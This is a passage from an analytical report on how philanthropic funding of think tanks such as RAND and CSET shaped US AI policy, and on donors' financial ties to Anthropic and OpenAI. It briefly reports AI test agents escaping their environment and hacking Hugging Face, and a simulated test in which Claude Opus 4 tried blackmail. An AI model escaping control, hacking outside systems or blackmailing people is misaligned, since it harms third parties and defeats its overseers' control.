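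| 5. Sellers of synthetic genes, and of machines that make them, must know their customers | The White House encourages sellers to screen customers; agencies make their research grantees buy from sellers who comply | Partial: a condition of federal funding, not a general requirement |
| 6. Sellers must screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for danger | The same framework, with criteria for dangerous sequences | Partial: no minimum length and the same limited reach |

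Cruz's claim is too strong. The order deals with the subjects of five recommendations but adopts none of them in full. In most cases Alstott asked the government to require companies to act, while Biden asked companies to report what they were doing or attached a condition to federal grants. The difference matters most for the third recommendation. Alstott compared his proposed assessments to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, but under the order a company that reported alarming test results could still release its model.

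The thresholds for clusters also differ more than they appear to. Alstott's example was a cluster of more than 10,000 advanced chips. Nvidia's best chip of 2023 could perform roughly one to two thousand trillion operations a second in AI training, depending on the numerical precision. A cluster therefore needed about 50,000 to 100,000 of them to reach 10²⁰ operations a second. Many clusters that Alstott wanted the government to know about would have been too small to report.

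The closest match is the figure of 10²⁶, which Alstott described as several times larger than any AI system made before. He and the White House are unlikely to have chosen the same number independently. RAND was advising the White House at about that time, but the testimony can't show whether Alstott suggested the number or heard it from officials who were already using it.

### RAND's account of its part in the order

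According to the letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee, Matheny said a few days before Biden signed the order that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. The letter contrasts that description with a December 2023 Politico report that RAND staff, including a senior information scientist (Alstott's title), had supplied "substantial" written drafts and been particularly involved in section 4.

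Both accounts can be true, because a think tank can send several pages of proposed text and officials can then rewrite most of it. RAND's drafts are not public, so readers cannot check how much of them survived. The differences between the testimony and the order at least show that the White House did not accept everything Alstott wanted.

RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday told Politico earlier that autumn that Open Philanthropy's gifts that year had not affected RAND's recommendations about long-term dangers from AI, and that its guidelines prevent funders from influencing its analysis. This is easier to believe in Alstott's case because he had worked on technology risks in government before joining RAND, so he already had the interest and the contacts. The gifts may still have given him more time and colleagues.

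He had tried a more ambitious approach that spring. On April 19, 2023, he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations established by eBay's founder, according to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It called for Congress to require licenses that would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI. Alstott said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it and his name off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted privacy because the document wasn't final.

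Matheny also recommended licensing, both before the House Science Committee and in the *Washington Post*. Congress did not enact it, and Biden did not include it in the order. RAND's researchers had access to all the relevant people and still failed to get the policy they seem to have wanted most, which is a reason to be cautious about claims of RAND's power.

Others were pressing for an order too. Center for American Progress' *The Needed Executive Actions to Address the Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argued for one in April, when ChatGPT was spreading quickly and prominent technology leaders were calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. The center, a liberal think tank close to the administration, thought a pause was unlikely and would not address the full range of harms. Biden's order was similarly broad, with provisions on privacy, fake images and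 the government's own hiring that had little to do with RAND's advice.

### What survives

Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Three days later, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, he told officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models. His administration's action plan that July described AI as a race for "global dominance".

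By 2026 the administration had become more cautious. O'Brien's *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reported that Trump signed a new order on June 2, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony over concerns about a similar policy. Under Executive Order 14409, companies may give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, but that it focuses on cybersecurity and the review is voluntary.

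The new order includes a voluntary version of the early government review that Alstott wanted and Biden had left out. It also drops the fixed computing threshold. Officials are instead to decide which models it covers through classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, a stronger step than anything in Biden's reporting duty. Some of the same ideas returned, but models had by then become much better at hacking, and officials may have reached those ideas without RAND's help.

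The chip controls of October 2022 have lasted longer. The Trump administration left them in place when it announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding a different measure, the "diffusion" rule, which Biden's Commerce Department had issued in January 2025, during his last week in office. That rule would have required licenses for advanced chips almost everywhere, with exemptions for close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could buy. Press accounts sometimes suggest that the 2022 controls were rescinded. The Washington Examiner, for example, discusses Buchanan's work on restricting exports to China and then writes that the Trump administration "ultimately rescinded the rule", which must refer to the diffusion rule.

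It has since been willing to relax them for particular chips. Supporters of sales argued in 2025 that Chinese companies would come to depend on Nvidia's products and invest in the American AI industry instead of their own. CNAS (2025) saw some merit in this, because developers who have learned Nvidia's software find it hard to switch. The argument resembles Khan and Flynn's case for keeping China dependent, except that its supporters wanted to sell more. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers its H200, an upgraded version of a chip that the 2022 rule had blocked, in return for a quarter of the revenue. Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the controls are in late 2026, because that depends on individual licensing decisions that the government does not normally publish.

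The results so far are also mixed. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* finds that the controls limited China's access to equipment for its next generation of chips, but that China invested more in its own industry and American companies lost sales that would have funded research. The increased Chinese investment and lost American sales count against CSET's prediction that equipment makers would recover, but that prediction was about the longer term and could still prove right.

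### How much the experts changed

The United States would probably have restricted China's access to advanced chips without CSET. Both parties wanted to slow China down, and the government was already blocking companies and machines when CSET began publishing. CSET more plausibly affected the design and timing of the policy, because Khan and his colleagues had worked out which machines mattered and which countries sold them, and some of the center's staff could then explain this to their new colleagues. Without that work, officials might have acted a year or two later or chosen less effective targets. This is a guess, since the internal records of the decision remain closed, but it fits the close match on equipment and the poor match on chips.

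RAND's part in the executive order is better documented, since its president acknowledged it. Biden would almost certainly have issued some order on AI that year. Without RAND, it might have had a vaguer reporting duty, different thresholds or weaker provisions on gene synthesis, which were among the parts most directly about catastrophic risk. The practical effect was modest, because the reporting duty applied only to models larger than any that existed when Alstott testified, and Trump ended it before many companies had trained a model that large.

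The order brought Open Philanthropy's concern about accidents into federal policy by making companies report whether their models could copy themselves and by naming escape from human control as a national security risk. The chip controls mainly served the competition framing. They may also have reduced the risk of accidents, if they kept powerful systems away from careless developers, but they gave China a reason to build its own chip industry and to see American AI policy as an attempt to hold it back.

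## Financial ties between donors, think tanks and AI companies

While Open Philanthropy was paying for expert advice on policies such as AI reporting requirements and chip export controls, its main donors and some of its staff had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Biden administration's reporting requirement applied to the kind of model both companies were trying to build, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep restricting chip exports.

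### The ties and their dates

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI's nonprofit $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said in 2023 that the money was for safety work and was "not an equity investment". Forbes India reports that neither Moskovitz and Tuna nor their foundation owns any of OpenAI. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in 2016 in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz founded and ran. In 2023, Adam D'Angelo sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Asana.

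The ties to Anthropic were closer. In 2021, Moskovitz invested in its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Luke Muehlhauser, who had handled Open Philanthropy's first AI grants to CSET and RAND, was one of Anthropic's four directors by October 2023, when *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* was published. A month earlier, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, had joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders that chooses some of the company's directors. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's director of AI strategy, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once roomed with her brother Dario, the chief executive.

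| Tie | Began | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI | 2017 | Past grant, no ownership |
| Moskovitz's shares in Anthropic | 2021 | In a nonprofit vehicle since early 2025 |
| Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board | By October 2023 | Apparently ended in 2024 |
| Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust | September 2023 | Apparently ended in December 2023 |
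| Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei | Before October 2023 | No sign that it has ended |

The end dates of the two seats are the least certain entries. Coverage of Anthropic's stock market listing names neither man as a director or trustee, but it does not give complete lists. The family tie may matter more now than the seats. *Coefficient Giving*, an undated copy of a Wikipedia entry, lists Karnofsky on the funder's board. If that is still correct, he helps govern the funder while married to the president of one of the companies its grantees study.

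The trust has had other links to the same donors. Kanika Bahl, a trustee from 2023 until January 2026, runs Evidence Action, a global health charity that has received $206 million from Moskovitz and Tuna. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined the trust in January 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). He was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, where Open Philanthropy had funded research on AI governance, and planned to leave in July. He also chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, one of CSET's donors.

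### What the Anthropic shares are worth

Tuna told Forbes India that the couple moved the shares into a nonprofit vehicle to put any "significant financial return" back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". The magazine estimated that the shares were worth $500 million in mid-November 2025. The Washington Examiner gives a similar figure for the transfer, but that is probably too high for early 2025, because Anthropic's value rose so much during the year. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion that spring, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic's $965B valuation creates 7 new AI billionaires worth $16.6B each*. By December a funding round valued it at $300 billion (Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) cites the *Financial Times* for this). A $500 million stake in a $300 billion company is about 0.17 percent, which would have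 been worth only about $100 million at the spring valuation.

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and had a market value of $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Six days later its shares closed 15 percent lower, at $82.79, a price reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. That implies a market value of about $1.5 trillion, 0.17 percent of which is about $2.5 billion.

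This is an extrapolation from the Forbes estimate, and it could easily be wrong by a billion dollars. Anthropic has issued many new shares since 2025, so each old holding is now a smaller part of the company. Forbes may have used a valuation other than $300 billion, and the nonprofit may have sold some of its shares. The prospectus can't confirm the figure because, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, it does not name investors who own less than 5 percent and were not selling.

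### Private gain and dependence

Moskovitz promised in 2023 that any money he made from Anthropic would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". A nonprofit now holds the shares, so critics no longer have to take his word for it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks he paid for policy advice to get richer.

The nonprofit still gains when Anthropic's share price rises. If its Anthropic shares are worth $2.5 billion and the price halves, it loses $1.25 billion. Coefficient Giving is on track to give away $2 billion this year, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026), so the loss would equal seven or eight months of grants. Moskovitz would be no poorer, but Coefficient Giving might have to cut programs, and some of its grantees might have to lay off staff. People who run a charity can care about its budget as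 much as business owners care about their profits, especially if they think the money saves lives.

Moskovitz's fortune depended little on Anthropic when Open Philanthropy made most of its grants to CSET and RAND. The shares were worth $100 million in early 2025, well under 1 percent of a fortune that Politico had put at nearly $19 billion in 2023. Open Philanthropy also launched CSET two years before Anthropic first raised money, so the stake is a poor explanation for the early grants. At $2.5 billion, the shares would be more than a tenth of the roughly $21 billion that Moskovitz and Good Ventures held in late 2025, which is a reason to watch later grants.

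No other donor to the same think tanks is publicly known to have made a comparable transfer. Jaan Tallinn, who gave to RAND's AI center, and Eric Schmidt, who gave to CSET and CNAS, are also investors in Anthropic, though the size of their holdings is not public. Google owns 13.4 percent of the company and Amazon 14.6 percent, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026), a newsletter article written partly by a machine but based on the prospectus. At a company value of $1.5 trillion, Google's stake is worth about $200 billion, roughly 80 times the estimate for Moskovitz's former shares, and the gains go to Google's shareholders.

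This complicates CSET's search for new donors, because two recent ones, Schmidt and Google's charitable arm, also have reason to care what happens to Anthropic.

### What a board or trust seat adds

RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said in 2023 that Matheny's role as an Anthropic trustee had been reviewed for conflicts of interest, and called him a "financially disinterested trustee". This seems accurate, since Anthropic says its trustees have no financial stake in the company.

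However, trustees choose directors for Anthropic and advise its leaders on how to increase the benefits of AI and reduce the risks. Matheny took on this role in September 2023, when RAND was helping the White House with the order that would impose the reporting duty. He may have done both jobs honestly, and he may have joined the trust because he wanted the company to be careful. But Hiday's reply did not address the possibility that a trustee could become attached to the company without owning any of it.

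Muehlhauser's position was harder to defend because, as a director of Anthropic, he had legal duties to the company. Levine said Muehlhauser held no financial interest in it. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with the public's. Muehlhauser was also helping to decide which think tanks Open Philanthropy would pay to study AI policy. If one of them had proposed a rule that would badly hurt Anthropic, he would have had both a duty to the company and a professional interest in the proposal. No published evidence shows that these overlapping roles affected a grant.

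Funders could also influence the company. Moskovitz said he had invested for the same reason he gave to nonprofits, to address the safety of advanced AI, and that such investments could draw attention to the problem. A seat on Anthropic's board let someone from Open Philanthropy raise safety concerns with the company's decision-makers. The trust has since gained power and now elects four of the seven directors. But it can't dismiss the chief executive directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the company's filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

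### Whether the policies favored the companies

A financial tie matters most if the funded experts recommend policies that make the company more valuable. Levine argued that they did the opposite, because rules for the most powerful models would impose costs on companies with vast resources, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought this would help start-ups and independent researchers, whose less dangerous systems the rules would not cover. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected licensing to entrench the largest companies because only a few could comply.

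A threshold like the one in Biden's executive order on AI can help some of Anthropic's competitors and hurt others. It exempts small companies entirely, so they gain a little when larger ones have to pay for tests and reports. But a company about to cross the threshold would be at a disadvantage if compliance cost the same for developers of every size. A cost of $20 million a year, for example, would be 2 percent of a $1 billion training budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one. Such a rule would raise Anthropic's costs but still protect it from the competitors closest to catching up.

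The companies disagreed about licensing, which makes it harder to argue that the funded experts were simply promoting the industry's wishes. Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Around the time he joined Anthropic's trust, Matheny was recommending a policy that one of the company's founders had publicly rejected. The chip controls are a better example of shared interests, since they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and Anthropic openly supports them.

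### Grants that depend on company listings

By September 2026, the couple's stake was no longer the main link between Anthropic's value and AI policy funding. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that donors would give away roughly $40 billion a year if they spent a tenth of this annually. If 5% of that went to Coefficient Giving, its budget would double.

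Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the new money. Berger replied that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he had "basically no idea" how much would come, since the potential donors are individuals making their own choices. Still, a funder that hopes to attract donations from several hundred wealthy employees of one company has some reason to avoid annoying them, even before any of them has given.

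Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies was becoming a "derivative" of their valuations, by analogy with a financial contract whose worth depends on the price of something else. Her example was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to analyze the attack its own agents had carried out on the developer platform Hugging Face. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. The example illustrates the future better than the past, because Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, which came from Facebook, had supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving had given away by then. (Facebook's parent company, Meta, also develops advanced AI, so the couple's wealth may never have been entirely separate from the industry.)

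Anthropic's listing in November showed how quickly the sums can change. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the pledged shares were worth about $131 billion, but by November 25 they had fallen back to slightly under $112 billion. That drop of $19 billion in less than a week was more than twice everything Coefficient Giving had ever given away. The founders could also change their minds, since the pledge is *'Voluntary, revocable'*, according to the headline of Canelakes (2026).

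Anthropic is also putting 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it will own and control. The company says it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, according to The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude*. Think tank research is usually neither, so the fund could presumably pay for studies of AI policy. A think tank that took the money would be funded directly by a company it might want the government to regulate. The OpenAI Foundation could create a similar problem, since it controls OpenAI and held a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion, when the company restructured in 2025.

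Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told the same newspaper that they tend to "reorient their programs toward where the money is". For a security think tank, this might mean more work on the risks Anthropic's staff worry about and fewer proposals that would reduce the value of those employees' shares. A program director who knew where next year's budget was likely to come from could make these changes without being told to.

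Some people in the field still criticize Anthropic openly. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that prominent AI safety figures broke with the company before the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. But people who speak this freely may never have expected a grant from Anthropic's employees, so their criticism is weak evidence that think tanks expecting such grants would be as candid.

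Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so think tanks have not yet had to decide how to treat most of this money. Coefficient Giving could reduce the risk to its grantees by selling donated shares immediately and, as it did when it launched CSET, committing funds for several years at a time. That would protect existing grants from a fall in the share price, but the next round of grants would still depend on donors whose remaining wealth was mostly in Anthropic.

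## The criticism of funder influence and the replies

Public criticism of these grants mostly began with Politico. In October 2023 it published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, and over the next four months it ran stories on RAND's part in Biden's executive order, on the government's new AI Safety Institute, and on lobbying by groups worried about AI catastrophe. Open Philanthropy had already listed many of the grants on its website. Politico connected them to the fellows working in Congress and to the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked people outside the network for their views.

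The AI researchers among the critics wanted Congress to regulate AI but feared it would regulate the wrong things. By late 2026 the most prominent critics were Trump administration officials, conservative writers and people in the technology industry, many of whom wanted as little regulation as possible.

### Distraction from present harms

Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, attended a closed Senate forum on AI the month before the article appeared. She thought AI systems were already discriminating against people, spreading misinformation, and threatening copyright and privacy. She feared that lawmakers preoccupied with existential danger would neglect these problems and write inappropriate rules.

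Her argument depends on attention being scarce. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian supported that premise, saying that Congress had a very short attention span for technology, so people sensed that it would act on AI once and then stop listening. If lawmakers used that one chance to try to prevent extinction, someone denied a loan by a biased algorithm might wait years for help. He also called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely its advocates thought a catastrophe was, and on what basis.

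The warnings reached some lawmakers. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from RAND's Jeff Alstott, among others, had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Groups with other priorities were organizing too. In late September 2023, Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union, the Algorithmic Justice League and Data for Black Lives held a briefing on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. But Raji thought this loose alliance was far weaker than a network with more money and a more uniform ideology.

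RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, replied that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside AI's other effects. CSET's Tessa Baker noted that some of her colleagues emphasized harm AI was already doing. Both replies were about what think tanks study, but Venkatasubramanian was worried about what Congress has time for. A think tank could study every kind of harm and still add to the problem he described if lawmakers only wanted to hear about one.

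Attention seems to be zero-sum in the short run but not over several years. Senators who spend a two-hour hearing on bioweapons can't spend those two hours on privacy, and an office whose only AI specialist came to work on catastrophic risk will probably hear more about that. Over several years, however, total attention to AI has grown. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes polling by David Shor from autumn 2026 in which AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. In the same polling, 80 percent of voters thought widespread job losses were likely and 64 percent thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival, so many must have thought both likely.

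Politicians have also addressed immediate harm and long-term danger together. Biden's order covered privacy and fake images as well as weapons. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes concern on the right about both kinds of risk. It also recounts testimony that the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, gave to Congress in September 2025. They say a chatbot encouraged him to kill himself.

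Some present harms have dropped off the federal agenda, but catastrophic risk does not appear to have displaced them. In March 2026 the Trump administration proposed a policy framework with seven priorities, including child protection, copyright and the workforce. Genevieve Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, found that the framework does not address bias, transparency or the environment, and addresses privacy only for children. Smith attributes these omissions to a belief that AI is neutral and that correcting its bias is political interference. Catastrophic risk is not one of the seven priorities either. It may still have crowded out some present harms in 2023, when the White House was more receptive and Congress was deciding what to work on.

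The charge that the risks were speculative has held up less well, because loss of control over AI has since harmed a company. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face, as the philosopher Peter Singer recounts in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. Within days Representative Ted Lieu introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", arguing that the danger was "no longer theoretical", according to The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*.

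The attack partly answers Venkatasubramanian's question. It is some evidence that AI agents can get past their developers' controls and do damage nobody intended. It is much weaker evidence about how likely they are to cause a catastrophe, since it hit one company and OpenAI was able to stop the agents. A policymaker could reasonably conclude that accidents deserve more attention than they got in 2023 and still find predictions of extinction unconvincing.

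### Capture by the leading companies

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring a license to work on advanced AI. Critics feared regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of rules that are supposed to restrain them. A license is a stronger barrier than a duty to run tests, because a company without a license can't compete at all. Venkatasubramanian summed up the message to lawmakers as "You should be scared out of your mind, and only I can help you." He thought any limit on who could do "risky" AI work would give the existing leaders an advantage.

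Some evidence supported this suspicion, since Sam Altman and several experts at institutions that Open Philanthropy funded had all called for licensing. Open Philanthropy replied that such rules would burden the largest companies most. That is a fairly good answer to anyone who thinks the experts were working for the companies, but a weaker one to Raji, who was predicting the rules' effect, because a rule can protect established companies whatever its drafters intended.

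Congress never passed a licensing law, so nobody has been able to check Raji's prediction directly. The closest test has been the Trump administration's AI policy, which Anton Leicht described in *The Flood* in July 2026 as "a licensing regime by executive fiat", sometimes draconian and sometimes lax. The government had put export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models and lifted them once the company added safeguards, according to a video report accompanying Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026). The controls at first restricted one of the companies Raji had expected to benefit, but Anthropic could still gain in the long run if smaller developers can't meet the same demands.

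The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, makes a version of the argument that does not depend on licensing. Its *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that the interest of governments and philanthropists in existential risk ended up strengthening government's relationship with the industry. Most safety work was voluntary and led by companies. Scale AI, for instance, worked with the US AI Safety Institute on evaluating models.

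This fits what happened better than the prediction about licensing does, since the reporting requirement Biden imposed did not last and the review Trump later introduced is voluntary. But Alstott, at least, had asked for much more than voluntary cooperation. The politicians who refused binding rules deserve most of the blame for the lack of them.

By autumn 2026 conservative commentators were making the capture argument too. In *The Resurgent Doomers*, the radio host Erick Erickson calls the alarm about AI "regulatory capture dressed up as the apocalypse". He thinks Anthropic wants Washington to hold back its competitors before Meta's open models catch up. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox 2026) accuses Anthropic of casting suspicion on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they compete with its own.

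Wilcox also cites a simulated test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail an engineer in 84 percent of runs. He thinks a company with that record should not lecture others about responsible AI. That may be a fair criticism of Anthropic, but the test result is a reason to take the company's warnings more seriously.

Thezvi replies that AI companies discourage current employees from talking about existential risk, and that the most worried employees often resign so that they can speak. If the companies were using fear as marketing, they would presumably encourage employees to talk about the risk. This is a good defense of the employees, but it works less well for Dario Amodei, who publishes his own warnings while running Anthropic.

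### The House letter on AI safety research

On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal science agency. Under Biden's order, NIST was setting up the AI Safety Institute, which would also fund outside researchers in AI safety. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Valerie Foushee's office, quotes the leaders' complaint that the field's findings were "often self-referential" and had not benefited enough from experts' criticism. They added that researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions.

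They thought good tests for successive generations of language models could take years to develop and didn't want NIST to rush. They asked the agency to award money transparently, to hold recipients to the same scientific standards as other federal research, and to brief the committee.

Foushee's office did not mention RAND, effective altruism or any private donor. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) likewise treated the letter as a request for details about funding and oversight. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* instead presented it as a warning about a planned partnership between NIST and RAND. Politico also quoted the letter's harsher passages, in which the six lawmakers accused outside groups of hiding "behind secrecy", and reported their complaint that NIST had announced no competition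 for its grants. The headline of DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023), published two weeks later, narrowed a complaint about a whole field to one about RAND.

The two subjects were related because the committee's objection also applied to RAND if NIST planned to give it money without a competition. But the objection was about how NIST awards grants, and it did not show that a donor had influenced RAND or that RAND had influenced NIST.

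The scientific complaint had some merit. RAND's security levels for model weights, published the following year, depended heavily on expert opinion, and RAND thanked one of Open Philanthropy's founders for help with the report. People who know one another and share assumptions can easily miss mistakes that an outsider would notice. But RAND published its methods and reported the experts' disagreements, so outsiders could at least see how uncertain the levels were.

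The committee's remedies, open competition and outside criticism, would have helped with this problem without excluding RAND or CSET. At least one signatory, Representative Jay Obernolte, still wanted the institute to succeed. According to Leicht, he and Representative Lori Trahan presented a draft bill in June 2026 that would strengthen and fund its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In return, the companies would get federal preemption of many state AI laws.

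Politico's October article reported that the Science Committee had itself hosted a Horizon fellow for AI policy. If the fellow was supposed to make the committee's leaders sympathetic to AI safety researchers, the effort apparently had little success. This is only weak evidence about funder influence, because the fellow may have had no part in the letter or may have agreed with it.

### Cruz's letter to RAND

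On September 13, 2024, less than eight weeks before the presidential election, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in Biden's order. The Senate Commerce Committee, on which Cruz was the senior Republican, published the letter. Cruz argued that the Biden administration had pressed social media companies to censor Americans, that regulating AI would let it do so again, and that RAND had helped with both. He also made the capture argument, writing that the order would discourage innovation and protect "powerful and established AI companies".

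He had some evidence that RAND worked on misinformation. The Department of Homeland Security had awarded it two contracts on the subject, in September 2021 and June 2022, the second without competition. In a 2023 paper on the metaverse, RAND researchers discussed government tracking of false information there. In April 2024, two other RAND researchers suggested that lawmakers consider setting basic requirements for content moderation by AI platforms.

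The contracts came from the government, and Cruz did not show that Open Philanthropy had paid for either paper. If RAND's misinformation work reflected a sponsor's wishes, the sponsor was probably the Department of Homeland Security. The evidence therefore shows little about donor influence, except that RAND's independence can come into question whoever is paying.

The censorship charge also fits the order poorly, because the reporting duty was about security and dangerous abilities. The provision closest to Cruz's concern, in the same part of the order, required the Commerce Department to study ways to label and detect AI-generated content. That study could eventually have affected what people see online, but the provision didn't let officials decide which opinions an AI model could express.

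Cruz got some details of the network wrong. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of OpenAI and Anthropic, although its money came mainly from a Facebook fortune. He wrote that Matheny sat on Anthropic's trust, which Matheny had apparently left nine months earlier. He had better grounds for asking about RAND's role in the order, since Matheny had acknowledged that role.

He gave RAND two weeks to provide documents and written answers. His first three demands were:

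- a detailed explanation of RAND's role in drafting the order;
- the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on it or advised the government about it, of former federal employees hired since Biden signed it, and of anyone whom another organization had paid for work at RAND since January 2021;
- a list of every federal grant and contract since January 2021 related to misinformation or AI.

The request about outside pay would have covered Horizon fellows at RAND. Cruz noted that Open Philanthropy funded Horizon and that Matheny sat on its board.

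RAND had already defended its independence to reporters and described its role as limited. Cruz rejected that description as an attempt to minimize RAND's work. Publishing RAND's drafts would have settled much of the disagreement. Trump revoked the order about four months after the letter.

Cruz relied on Politico's reporting for much of his case about RAND. He also cited "The Siren Song of 'AI Safety'", an article in Tech Policy Press, which later published Genevieve Smith's complaint that federal policy ignored bias. Cruz used other people's research on who paid whom, but he did not want the rules that Raji wanted. Smith quotes him warning the Commerce Committee that the United States could not let regulation, "even the supposedly benign kind", choke innovation.

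### Industry money and the Washington Examiner

Companies and investors began spending heavily on AI politics in 2025. Compact's *How Trump Can Save the Future* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that Silicon Valley was putting more than $100 million into political groups opposed to strict AI regulation. One of these groups, Leading the Future, is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of its top backers, according to Gizmodo's *There's an AI Industry Civil War Brewing in D.C.*

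Some of this campaigning used the language of present harms. Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reported that in November 2025 the super PAC's nonprofit arm aimed advertisements at policymakers, calling for standards that would protect children, jobs and intellectual property while letting American companies win. Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the group opposed, said it seemed to be "searching for a boogeyman".

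The industry also claimed that a "vast force" was trying to slow AI down. Compact answered that this force consisted mainly of parents, state lawmakers and child safety advocates with little power. That describes many supporters of regulation but leaves out the wealthy ones. Public First, a rival political network, gets most of its money from Anthropic, according to The Stanford Review. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported on a campaign to win Republican support for safeguards in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*. A day earlier, she had reported that Amodei was giving $1 million to a super PAC that favors AI safeguards. By the summer of 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic were funding opposite sides of the argument over regulation.

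The Washington Examiner, a conservative newspaper, examined the older philanthropic network in a late 2025 article on Horizon. It identified two fellows whose published profiles mentioned work on export controls, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department's export control bureau. Both received offers to keep working in government. The newspaper also reported that Senator Jim Banks's office had a Horizon fellow when it worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China.

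This is weak evidence that the fellows changed policy for a donor's benefit. The Examiner itself noted that national security hawks also supported the controls, so a senator worried about China would have had reason to write those letters even without a fellow.

In September, the newspaper followed its April 2026 report on Ben Buchanan's loan to the White House with *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), which reported that allies of the company were backing organizations that warn about AI. Wilcox made a similar complaint about the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which Moskovitz helps fund and which has placed fellows at the *Guardian* and *Fast Company*. Its links to Moskovitz are worth knowing when reading a fellow's article, but they don't show whether the article is wrong.

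### The attacks of autumn 2026

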